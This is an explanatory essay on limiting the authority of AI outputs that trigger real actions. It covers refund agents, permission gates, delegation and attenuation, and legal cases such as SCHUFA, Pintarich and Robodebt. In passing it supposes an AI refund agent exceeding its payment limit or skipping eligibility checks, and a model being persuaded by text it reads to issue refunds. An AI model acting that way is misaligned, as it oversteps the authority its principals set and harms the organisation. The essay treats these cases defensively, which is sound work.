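# Limiting the authority of AI outputs that trigger action

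## From output to action: what authority means here

An interpretive output is whatever an AI system produces when it reads a situation, such as a fraud score for a bank payment, a summary of a hospital patient's file, a classification or a proposed next step. It changes nothing by itself. It becomes an action-bearing output when another system or an official uses it as the input to an act with real effects, such as freezing an account. The output then carries authority, whether or not anybody planned it, and somebody has to decide how much. This problem is older than AI. Lawyers have long argued about what a clerk may sign for on a company's behalf, and computer-security engineers have worked for sixty years on what each program may do to each file.

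AI agents have made it more urgent to limit the authority of AI outputs. An AI agent is a model with tools through which it can act, often over many steps, so a system that reads a refund request can also issue the refund. Such agents are already commercial products. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers new features in Amazon Web Services' customer-service software.

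Suppose an online retailer runs a refund agent that reads customers' messages, judges whether the company owes a refund, and can trigger the payment. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well AI models grade the step-by-step records of other agents, contains a workable set of duties for such an agent. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the refund policy for that item, and confirm eligibility before triggering a payment. It must then refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check allowed, or escalate the case if the customer is not eligible. These duties are sensible, but they do not by themselves limit what the agent can do. If it skips the eligibility check, the payment still goes through unless some other component stops it.

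A benefits office uses software to compare the income claimants declared with other income records and infer that some claimants were overpaid. If the software gets an overpayment wrong, the claimant bears the loss, whereas the retailer bears the loss when its refund agent overpays. The claimant did not request the calculation, may not know it took place, and cannot switch to another benefits office.

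### Output, decision, action

A customer writes that her £40 kettle arrived cracked, and the model produces the output "refund this customer". The company's rules treat the refund as due, which is the decision. The payment system then sends £40, which is the action. The executing system is the component that produces the effect, here the payment system. At the benefits office, the output is "overpaid by £1,400", the decision is the office's determination that the claimant owes the money, and the action is a ledger entry that takes £50 off each later payment.

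In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) base their account of AI agents on this split and also use a refund as an example. In their version, a planning component makes the decision by adopting the model's text "process the refund" as the next step of its plan. The decision can therefore come from a written company rule, an official or another piece of software, as long as it remains a separate event with its own control.

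Where software passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command, they write, the system "has no governance at all, whatever its guardrails". Holding refunds to £200, for example, requires a gate, which is a check outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed action. The gate has to compare each proposed refund with the limit before the money is sent. A system that executes the model's text directly has no step where this can happen, so if the model writes "refund £2,000", £2,000 leaves the account. The retailer can instruct the model carefully beforehand or try to recover the money afterwards, but anyone who can persuade the model to write a refund command can get that refund paid.

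"No governance at all" slightly overstates the case, because the retailer could cap the damage by keeping only £5,000 in the account that the payment tool draws on. But that cap works because it is in the executing system, outside the model, so the example still supports the general rule.

### Capability, permission and authority

Capability is what a system is technically able to do, and authority is the right to do it. The distinction is easy to lose in software. Bucci and Lu discuss it in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops standards for digital identity. They point out that human organisations keep the two apart through rules, professional norms and employees who understand that being able to do something is not permission to do it. Software needs explicit controls instead,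 and without them a system acts to the limit of what it can do.

Accuracy does not ensure that an agent stays within its authority, or that its authority was set correctly. Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent pay up to £200, and the agent correctly works out that the company owes a customer £900 for a dead laptop and pays it. The customer and the sum are right, but the agent had no authority to make the payment. Preventing this requires an enforced limit. Now suppose that whoever drafted the refund policy forgot to exclude gift cards that customers had already spent, and the agent refunds four hundred of them at £50 each. The company has lost £20,000, even though every payment was within the agent's authority. Preventing this requires a better policy.

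Permission causes more confusion than either of the other two words. In software, a permission is an access setting that lets a program with a particular key call a particular function. Wei and Xiong (2026) write in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." A permission to call the refund function doesn't specify whose order may be refunded, for how much or how many times. They also trace how a policy loses this kind of detail. It starts as "send summary S to Alice", becomes a credential that allows its holder to send mail, and then becomes a check that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none enforces the original restriction. In the retailer's case, "refund verified customers up to £200" becomes a key for the refund function and then a check that the key has not expired, so the £900 payment passes.

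Their remedy is to define an agent's authority by its effects on a given task: what it may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, how much it may spend. They specify this design but have not measured it in use. The idea behind it is sound all the same, and the term executable authority follows it: the right, held by or through a system, to bring about an effect such as a payment, a refusal or a deletion. (Security engineers also use "capability" for an unforgeable token that carries a right to act, which is close to the opposite of the everyday meaning.)

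Bucci and Lu hold that a system that only gives advice exercises no authority, because authority begins with execution. This view fits the benefits office badly if an officer there signs whatever the software infers. They partly concede this, describing arrangements in which software shapes outcomes by filtering, ranking or routing cases, without formally deciding them.

### Authority as a legal power

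The legal term for this kind of authority is a power. In *Hohfeld on Rights*, the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1919) complained that lawyers used "right" for several different things, and he distinguished powers from the others. A person has a legal power when acts under that person's control can change somebody's legal position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck. The order creates a duty that the midshipman did not have before. An admiral, who can relieve the captain of command, has a power over the captain's power.

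A legal power takes very little physical effort to use. In one of Hohfeld's cases, A posts B an offer to sell a plot of land for $10,000. B can now bind them both to the sale by dropping an acceptance in the letter box. If the land is worth $15,000, that power is worth about $5,000 to B. Software is well suited to such acts. A payment instruction is a few characters long, and its effect on anyone's legal position depends on the rules around it.

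Hohfeld called the absence of a power a disability. He also named the other side of each relation. If you have a power over my legal position, I have a liability, which here means that you can change my position, not that I owe damages. If you have a disability, I have an immunity, so you can't change my position. Hohfeld thought the powers of public officers were comparable to those of agents, and he gave the example of a sheriff who can sell a debtor's property under a court's writ. Without the writ, the sheriff has a disability, and the owner keeps the property whatever the sheriff believes about the debt.

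The same applies to the benefits office. If no law lets it create a debt from an inference, the output "overpaid by £1,400" creates no debt, however accurate the arithmetic. In the well-known Robodebt scheme, Australia's government raised debts from inferences without that legal authority. The retailer is less constrained, because a company can generally give away its own money.

Hohfeld also distinguishes a legal power from two things that usually come with it, the physical power to do the necessary acts and the privilege of doing them, which means having no duty not to do them. A landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z can still sign the deed and still has the legal power to sell to Z, but lacks the privilege with respect to Y. Physical power corresponds to capability and legal power to authority, while privilege is close to permission in the everyday sense.

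In ordinary business too, an employee can bind a company to a promise they weren't permitted to make. Suppose a manager tells support staff never to promise more than £200, but the company tells customers on its website that support staff settle all refund claims. An employee who promises £900 breaks a duty to the company but may still bind it. Lawyers call this ostensible authority, which, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, arises when the principal's own words or conduct represent to an outsider that the agent has authority, and the outsider reasonably relies on that. Actual authority is what the principal conferred, expressly or by implication.

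A principal is the person or body whose authority an agent exercises. It is doubtful that software can be an agent in the full legal sense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the American definition of agency requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent to agree to do so. Software can't agree to anything, so the refund agent is an agent only in the engineer's sense, and the power it exercises remains the company's. Bucci and Lu reach the same conclusion on technical grounds, arguing that no automated system generates its own authority.

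Hohfeld called the word "authority" "very ambiguous and slippery" because people use it both for the facts that pass between principal and agent and for the powers that those facts create. The same distinction applies to software, where the fact that a system has an access key doesn't settle whether it has any legal power to act.

### Passing authority on

Delegation is when a principal gives part of its authority to another person or system. For example, the retailer's board, which can spend the company's money, lets the head of customer service approve refunds of up to £1,000 an order and £50,000 a month until the end of December. She lets the refund agent pay up to £200 an order and £10,000 a month, but only if it has confirmed the customer's identity, and only until the end of June. Each step narrows the authority. Attenuation is the rule that delegation may narrow authority but never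 widen it.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems made of many agents, states the rule exactly. Write p for the parent delegation and c for the child:

- Permissions(c) ⊆ Permissions(p)
- Scope(c) ⊆ Scope(p)
- Budget(c) ≤ Remaining budget(p)
- End date(c) ≤ End date(p)

A person can delegate only the part of their limit that they haven't used. If the head of customer service has used £44,000 of her £50,000 this month, she has £6,000 to pass on, and if she runs two agents they have to share it. The system also has to check and deduct each amount in a single atomic step, so that two agents asking at the same instant cannot both spend the last pound. An agent that needs more than its parent holds must get it from someone who has enough.

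These conditions allow the child to hold as much authority as the parent. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, likewise let a delegate pass on everything it holds, but no more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for a stricter rule, under which an agent delegating a sub-task passes on only the resources that sub-task requires. This is better practice and much harder to automate. A program can easily compare two lists of permissions, but predicting what a task will need is difficult when, as Wei and Xiong stress, the agent has not yet chosen its plan.

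The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* repeats an example from Alan Karp, who edits the Foundation's drafts. An army needs to pass orders down the chain of command to a private, but without attenuation, "that private ends up with permission to launch nukes."

Darapaneni and colleagues work through a milder case in a state revenue department that uses several agents. One agent requests that the next agent receive a refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees. The requesting agent has neither, so the handoff passes on only the right to update records. This prevents the refund without relying on a filter to detect anything suspicious.

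They also estimate how much the rule reduces risk. Suppose each request in a chain has probability ε of exceeding the sender's authority. If nothing stops such requests, a chain of k handoffs ends outside the original authority with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 8 per cent, that is 22.1 per cent for three handoffs and 48.7 per cent for eight. If attenuation blocks 95 per cent of these requests, the probability for eight handoffs falls to 3.16 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and the formula treats the handoffs as independent, which is wrong if one attacker controls what enters the chain. It also leaves out cases where an agent misunderstands its goal but stays within its authority. Still, risk grows with the number of handoffs, which is a good reason to keep chains short.

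None of this works if people share credentials. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, compare sharing credentials to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club cannot tell which of you came in, and you cannot shut the friend out without changing your own code. They call this impersonation. In a true delegation, the principal can revoke each delegation separately and trace each use to the delegate. If the head of customer service gives the refund agent her login, the agent's payments look like hers, and stopping the agent means locking her out too.

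Delegated authority also has to end, either on a date fixed beforehand (expiry) or earlier (revocation). Bucci, Caballero and Karp warn that a delegation with no defined end becomes a standing one, which outlives the reasons for it. They add that an end date is only a practical safeguard, and that authority should end as soon as it is no longer justified.

Revocation may not take effect immediately. If the manager revokes the refund agent's authority during a wave of fraud, a payment may already be on its way, and Bucci and Lu regard this race between revocation and payment as unavoidable. Somebody has to decide in advance whether payments in progress go through. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that each delegation record the longest revocation delay the organisation will tolerate, and that high-risk acts use short-lived delegations.

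Anyone limiting the refund agent or the benefits software therefore has to answer several questions, roughly in this order. Does the output already settle the matter in practice, whoever formally makes the decision? What legal power supports the result, who holds it, and does the law leave the choice to that person's judgement (discretion) or fix it by the facts? How much may the system do without a person? What must a gate verify before it issues a grant (permission for one specified action within a stated time)? Can a customer's message, or any other text the model reads, influence the action? How much can the system pay out or claw back, how fast and how many times, before something stops it? Who has the power to override the system's result (replace it with a different one), and does that person ever use it? When a payment or a debt is wrong, who is accountable, what records will show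 what happened, and can anyone undo it?

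## Recognising when an output already decides the matter

A bank's software marks a loan application "recommend refusal", and the bank calls the mark advice. That description is right if loan officers read the file and often lend anyway, but wrong if the refusal letter goes out whatever an officer might have thought, because the mark then decides the outcome. Organisations have a reason to prefer the word "recommendation", because a decision often brings legal duties that advice does not.

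### The view that advice carries no authority

Bucci and Lu hold that authority begins with execution, which they define as an operation that "commits resources or changes the state of its operational environment". Engineers can use this definition to decide where to put a gate.

The definition works well for the refund agent, since paying is an operation, but badly for refusals. When a bank turns down a loan, its accounts don't change. Read literally, the definition implies that neither the software nor the bank exercised any authority, although the applicant has lost the house she wanted to buy. The same problem arises when an office never starts paying a benefit.

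The doctrine Gautier Dorval sets out in *Authority Governance (Layer 3)* (2026) handles refusals better. Under it, an output carries executable authority only if three conditions hold. The first is exposure, meaning the output goes into a system, agent or workflow that can act. The second is impact, a real effect on somebody's rights, money, access, status or reputation, among other things. The third is delegation, meaning a share of authority has "effectively" passed to the system.

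Dorval self-published this doctrine. He gives the definitions but keeps the permission logic, the gates and the escalation rules private, so nobody outside can check whether they work. The conditions are still a reasonable checklist, but the third is hard to apply because "effectively" is ambiguous. If it means that somebody granted the authority, an organisation can escape the test by never granting any. A German credit agency made much the same argument about its own scores, and the EU's highest court rejected it. If "effectively" means that people behave as though the system had authority, the condition is right but only restates the problem, and Dorval gives no way to measure it.

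### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. Its score is the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

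The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) on the academic site Verfassungsblog, this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret the article.

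In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court split Article 22 into three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. They thought it wide enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that this condition was met, because SCHUFA's system generated the score automatically from personal data. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases".

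The court concluded that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, so that it plays a determining role in granting credit. The court applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, not to the whole process from score to refusal. A loan officer who opened every file would therefore have made no difference to that condition. The officer matters only to the question of the score's effect, and only if they sometimes lend to people with poor scores.

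The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and SCHUFA's calculation was mere preparation, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind the score, because that right applies only to automated decisions. She might be able to demand an explanation from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't have the information. Two firms could also avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, although a single firm that scored and refused her automatically would have to comply.

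Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute on scoring, which regulated how scores are used but not how they are calculated.

The CJEU did not put a number on "strongly". It adopted the Wiesbaden court's phrase "almost all cases" and did not say whether 80 per cent would have been enough. SCHUFA might also sell the same score to one lender that follows it and to another that weighs it against its own records. The calculation would be a decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, so SCHUFA has to know how its customers use the score to know its own legal position. That is awkward, but SCHUFA can ask its customers or specify the use in its contracts, while OQ could do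 neither.

### A letter that decided nothing

An Australian case went the other way. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. After discussing payment with both men, a tax officer entered details into a computer template and sent the letter it generated without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later maintained that he still owed the rest of the interest, though in 2016 it agreed to cancel part of that. Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the remaining interest, so the office had nothing left to decide.

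In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the natural reading of the letter was a full settlement, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so large a sum. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought this type of situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

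Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this description "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter, and then signed it without reading it and noticing the typist's mistake, nobody would say the office had made no decision. Kerr also objected that an agency could otherwise disown any letter by pointing to a difference between what its officer thought and what the letter said. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, and pointed out that the bank had also relied on the letter when it lent money.

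In *Pintarich*, neither the officer nor the template had assessed the request for cancellation, so the case is not a ruling that computers cannot decide. But the majority's reasoning would also apply to a program that did assess such a request, because the program would still lack a mental process in the ordinary sense. Parliament can avoid this problem by statute. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, identified 35 Australian federal laws that let computers make decisions, most of them with a clause that treats the computer's decision as the official's own. Where such a clause applies, a court does not need to look for a mental process.

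The two courts were also answering different questions. The CJEU had to determine whether a protective rule applied, and a broad meaning of "decision" gave OQ more protection. The Federal Court had to determine whether an official had used a discretionary power, under a statute that required him to be satisfied of certain things first. Both rulings could be correct law. But Kerr's approach is a much better guide to recognising a decision in practice, because it relies on things an outsider can observe. Pintarich could not have known what the officer had thought about the interest.

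The case is also a warning to organisations that people will borrow money because of an output that looks final. If an organisation doesn't want to be bound by the output, it should say so in the letter.

### "Solely" automated and "meaningful" involvement

In the EU, the test is still whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 of the GDPR puts it. Read literally, that word lets an organisation escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result. Breaches can be expensive, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links automated decisions under Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

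The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's post-Brexit version of the regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so having an employee merely click to approve an output no longer avoids the rules. The Act also lets organisations automate many more significant decisions than before, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, as describing this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right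 of challenge with safeguards".

The latest guidance on "meaningful" human involvement is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft the ICO published on 31 March. Under the draft, the reviewer of every decision should assess it while the review can still change it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the result. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or only typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

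The ICO does not count some outputs as decisions, because they involve no evaluation of a person. For example, a till that rejects a payment card is applying a person's earlier decision about which cards the shop takes. But a lettings platform itself makes a decision when it analyses a tenant's history and behaviour and then blocks the lease.

One of the ICO's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a reviewer is meaningfully involved. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. It may well be, but the same description would fit a manager who has reviewed 400 such flags and issued 400 warnings. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The law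 firm Hogan Lovells expected final guidance in the summer, after a consultation that ran until 29 May. The ICO also intends the guidance to inform a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

Under either wording, the safeguards apply in full or not at all. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the British safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026, do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A claimant therefore gets none of them if the case officer spent ten minutes thinking carefully about a misleading AI summary. Australia has a broader duty of disclosure. According to the privacy regulator's notice, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), organisations covered by the privacy principles must disclose in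 their privacy policies the use of programs that "make or inform" decisions significantly affecting people. This duty covers programs that only make recommendations, but it requires nothing of the organisation beyond disclosure.

The EU may change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that under the package Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, and EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

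The Council's presidency kept to this position in April 2026. In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to national delegations, it proposed keeping the prohibition and clarifying one exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help an online lender justify automatic refusals, but it would not change what counts as a decision. The Council announced its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply unchanged.

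### A test from the organisation's own records

An organisation can assess whether its recommendations are decisions, without waiting for a court, by checking how often the result differs from the output, who is allowed to depart from the output, and what happens if nobody acts.

The departure rate is the share of cases in which the final result differs from what the system proposed. The organisation should calculate it separately for each kind of output, because an overall rate can hide a low rate for one kind. Suppose a lender's software marks 9,000 applications "lend" and 1,000 "refuse". Officers turn down 1,800 of the first group and lend to 10 of the second. The departure rate for people marked "refuse" is 1 per cent, so the software is deciding their cases, much as SCHUFA's scores did. The overall rate of 18.1 per cent (1,810 in 10,000) hides this because it makes the officers' judgement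 look independent.

A low override rate doesn't prove that officers defer to the software, since the software could be right 99 per cent of the time. To find out, the lender can give officers a random sample of the "refuse" files with the recommendation removed. If they would lend to 15 per cent of those applicants, but lend to only 1 per cent when they see the recommendation, the recommendation is deciding the result for about 14 applicants in every 100. This test doesn't show whether the officers or the software judge borrowers more accurately.

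The organisation should be able to name the role that may depart from the output and show that the person in it has the authority, information and time to do so. Sometimes nobody has the authority. When Australia introduced an algorithm to set older people's home-care support, assessors had no power to override the result. More often, someone has the formal power but lacks the information. A bank officer free to ignore a SCHUFA score would still have had little basis for disputing it, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

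The third question is usually the easiest to answer, and it can settle the matter alone. An output that would take effect even if everyone with the power to depart from it were absent for a day is a decision, however many reviewers are assigned to it. If nothing would happen until they returned, the output may be advice, and the departure rate will show whether they treat it that way. For refusals, the organisation also has to check deadlines, because an application that lapses after 30 days without an answer has been refused by default.

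Suppose a bank's fraud software scores each transaction and freezes the account as soon as a score passes a threshold. An analyst reviews the case later and can lift the freeze, but has no opportunity to prevent it. If the software raises 2,000 flags a month and analysts unfreeze 300 of the accounts after an average of a day and a half, the bank could report a departure rate of 15 per cent and describe its flags as recommendations to the fraud team. But the departure rate was zero when customers lost access to their money, and all 2,000 accounts would have stayed frozen if no analyst had acted.

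So the flag is the decision to freeze, and the analyst later makes a separate decision about whether to keep the freeze. The ICO similarly gives an automated account freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant, and it requires human involvement before the decision takes effect, so the analyst's review a day and a half later comes too late. If the bank buys its fraud scores from another company and freezes every account above the threshold, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that, in the EU, the supplier's calculation is also a decision.

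Bucci and Lu recommend that a system decline to proceed whenever it cannot verify that an action is authorised. This is good advice for a single suspicious payment. Freezing the whole account is different, though a security engineer might consider it the cautious option, because it also stops the customer's payments for rent and groceries, which nobody had any reason to suspect.

The bank could instead hold only the suspicious payment for two hours, release it unless an analyst confirms the suspicion, and require an analyst's approval to freeze the whole account. The hold would still be automatic, but its effect would usually be much smaller, and the account would stay open if no analyst responded. The bank may have good reason to reject this design, because a thief can empty an account in minutes. It can keep the immediate freeze if the law allows it, but it must then treat each flag as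 an automated decision about a customer, with a legal basis and a quick way for the customer to reach someone who can lift the freeze.

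## Finding the legal power for an automated decision

Once an output counts as a decision, somebody needs the legal power to make it. A bank that freezes an account usually gets that power from its contract with the customer. A public body usually needs a statute, and statutes tend to give powers to a particular office-holder, in phrases such as "the Secretary may determine" or "if the Commissioner is satisfied". So before "overpaid by £1,400" creates a debt, the benefits office has to show that the law allows a debt on those grounds and that a program may find, in place of the office-holder, that those grounds exist.

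Common-law courts have no special doctrine for programs. They have rules about human subordinates, which lawyers now try to apply to software.

### The rule against sub-delegation

If Parliament gives someone a power, they must exercise it personally unless the statute expressly or by implication lets them delegate it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a London board with the power to suspend dock workers had left suspensions to its port manager. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions void, although the board could have suspended the men itself.

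*Allingham v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries* (1948) is closer to the way departments use software. A wartime committee had the power to direct what farmers grew. It decided that one farmer should grow eight acres of sugar beet and left its executive officer to choose the field. The court held the direction invalid because the committee itself had to choose the field.

Using a program is arguably not delegation. A delegate has to be someone who can hold a power, and a program can't hold one. An official who looks up a payment in a printed table of rates has not delegated anything to the table. On this view, the program is a tool and the official still makes the decision.

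The tool argument requires somebody to use the tool to decide, but if software assesses 5,000 claims overnight and sends out the letters, no official has considered any of them. The argument still works where the law allows only one result on the facts, because the official who approved the program has in effect approved the only lawful answer to every case. It works badly where the law leaves a choice, such as the choice of field in *Allingham*.

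An agency also can't establish legal power for an automated decision by denying that the program is a delegate. Many statutes let an office-holder delegate to "an officer of the department", but this doesn't cover a program, because a program isn't an officer. The power therefore stays with the office-holder, who never exercised it.

Parliament can lift the rule, and careful drafters do so even for small matters. One example comes from the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities. Amendments passed in August 2026 let the minister set maximum prices by referring to documents, some of them spreadsheets, that the scheme's agency keeps on its website. When the agency updates a spreadsheet, the legal maximum changes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the amendments therefore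 authorise any sub-delegation involved.

### Carltona and the responsible official

The courts don't hold ministers to a strict version of this rule, because ministers could not work under one. During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a food factory under emergency regulations, and an assistant secretary in the Ministry of Works signed the notice. The owners argued that the people who formally held the power had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene held that officials normally exercise ministers' powers, and that "public business could not be carried on if that were not the case". The official's decision is legally the minister's own, so no delegation takes place, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

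Lord Greene's argument from volume applies even more strongly to software. The NDIS agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says staff could not do this by hand. The minister or chief executive can also answer for a program's results, as they would for a clerk's.

But Lord Greene was describing "responsible officials". He added that a minister who gave an important matter to somebody too junior would have to answer for that choice. He assumed that a department could train, question and discipline its officials, and that they might consult someone if a case looked odd, none of which is true of a program.

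The doctrine also does not apply when a decision's consequences are serious enough. In 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial, under an order that a junior minister had made. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider such an order personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. A program certainly cannot make a decision that even a junior minister cannot make for the Secretary of State.

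Britain's Parliament has legislated for decisions by computer rather than relying on Carltona. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for its operation. This suggests that a department would be unwise to depend on Carltona alone, though it doesn't prove that the doctrine excludes software, because Parliament sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

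### The rule against fettering discretion

An official with discretion may adopt a policy but may not follow it blindly. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board had discretion to give grants for new equipment, and its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that a large department might have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

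A program can apply the £25 limit perfectly, but British Oxygen would be heard only if somebody had built a way for the company to make its case to a person who can depart from the limit. An online form makes this harder, since it often has no box for unusual facts.

However, human officials also apply policies mechanically, especially when many cases are waiting. If a program decides the routine applications and sends the rest to staff, they may be able to give unusual applicants more attention than an overworked office would. This depends on how the program sorts applications, because an unusual case will look routine if the form did not record the relevant circumstances.

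When the facts alone determine the result, an administrator has no discretion for automation to fetter. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, distinguish such decisions from discretionary ones using two imaginary benefits. The first goes to anybody listed as a citizen in a particular database, which a program can check at least as reliably as a clerk. The second goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, which requires a judgement about each person's life. They also cite the New South Wales Ombudsman, who concluded that if automation stops an administrator from exercising genuine discretion, the results are unlawful. The Ombudsman applied this even to administrators who formally keep the discretion but no longer use it.

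### Robodebt: an inference treated as proof

For the main working-age benefits in Australia, the amount due for each fortnight depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. A debt arises only if the person received more than the law allowed for that period. From 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared its benefit records with the tax office's records of annual pay. Where the two didn't match, it asked people to explain earnings that were sometimes several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce the evidence, the system spread the annual pay evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

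Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. Averaging her annual pay of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

A simplified example shows how the false debt arises. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The recipient earned nothing, so she was due the full A$600 she received each fortnight. If the system wrongly assumes she earned A$1,000 a fortnight, it calculates that she was due only A$90 and was overpaid by A$510. Over the 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$6,630 that she does not owe.

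The annual figure gives the total of 26 fortnightly amounts but not the amount for any one fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same all year, and it can also favour the claimant. Under the same simplified rules, someone who earned nothing in one fortnight and A$300 in the next was due A$600 and then A$510. Averaged at A$150 a fortnight, they appear to have been due A$600 both times, which hides a real overpayment of A$90. The false debts fall mainly on people who worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, as many people on unemployment benefit do.

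Staff had used averaging before the automated scheme, but they had also contacted employers for the actual figures. They did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week, and the people accused had to find their old payslips themselves.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. From 2017, tribunal members set such debts aside. The government continued the scheme and didn't appeal these decisions. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling against it. The government conceded only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged a debt of about A$2,750 in the Federal Court. The court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand was not valid, because averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker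 that she owed the money.

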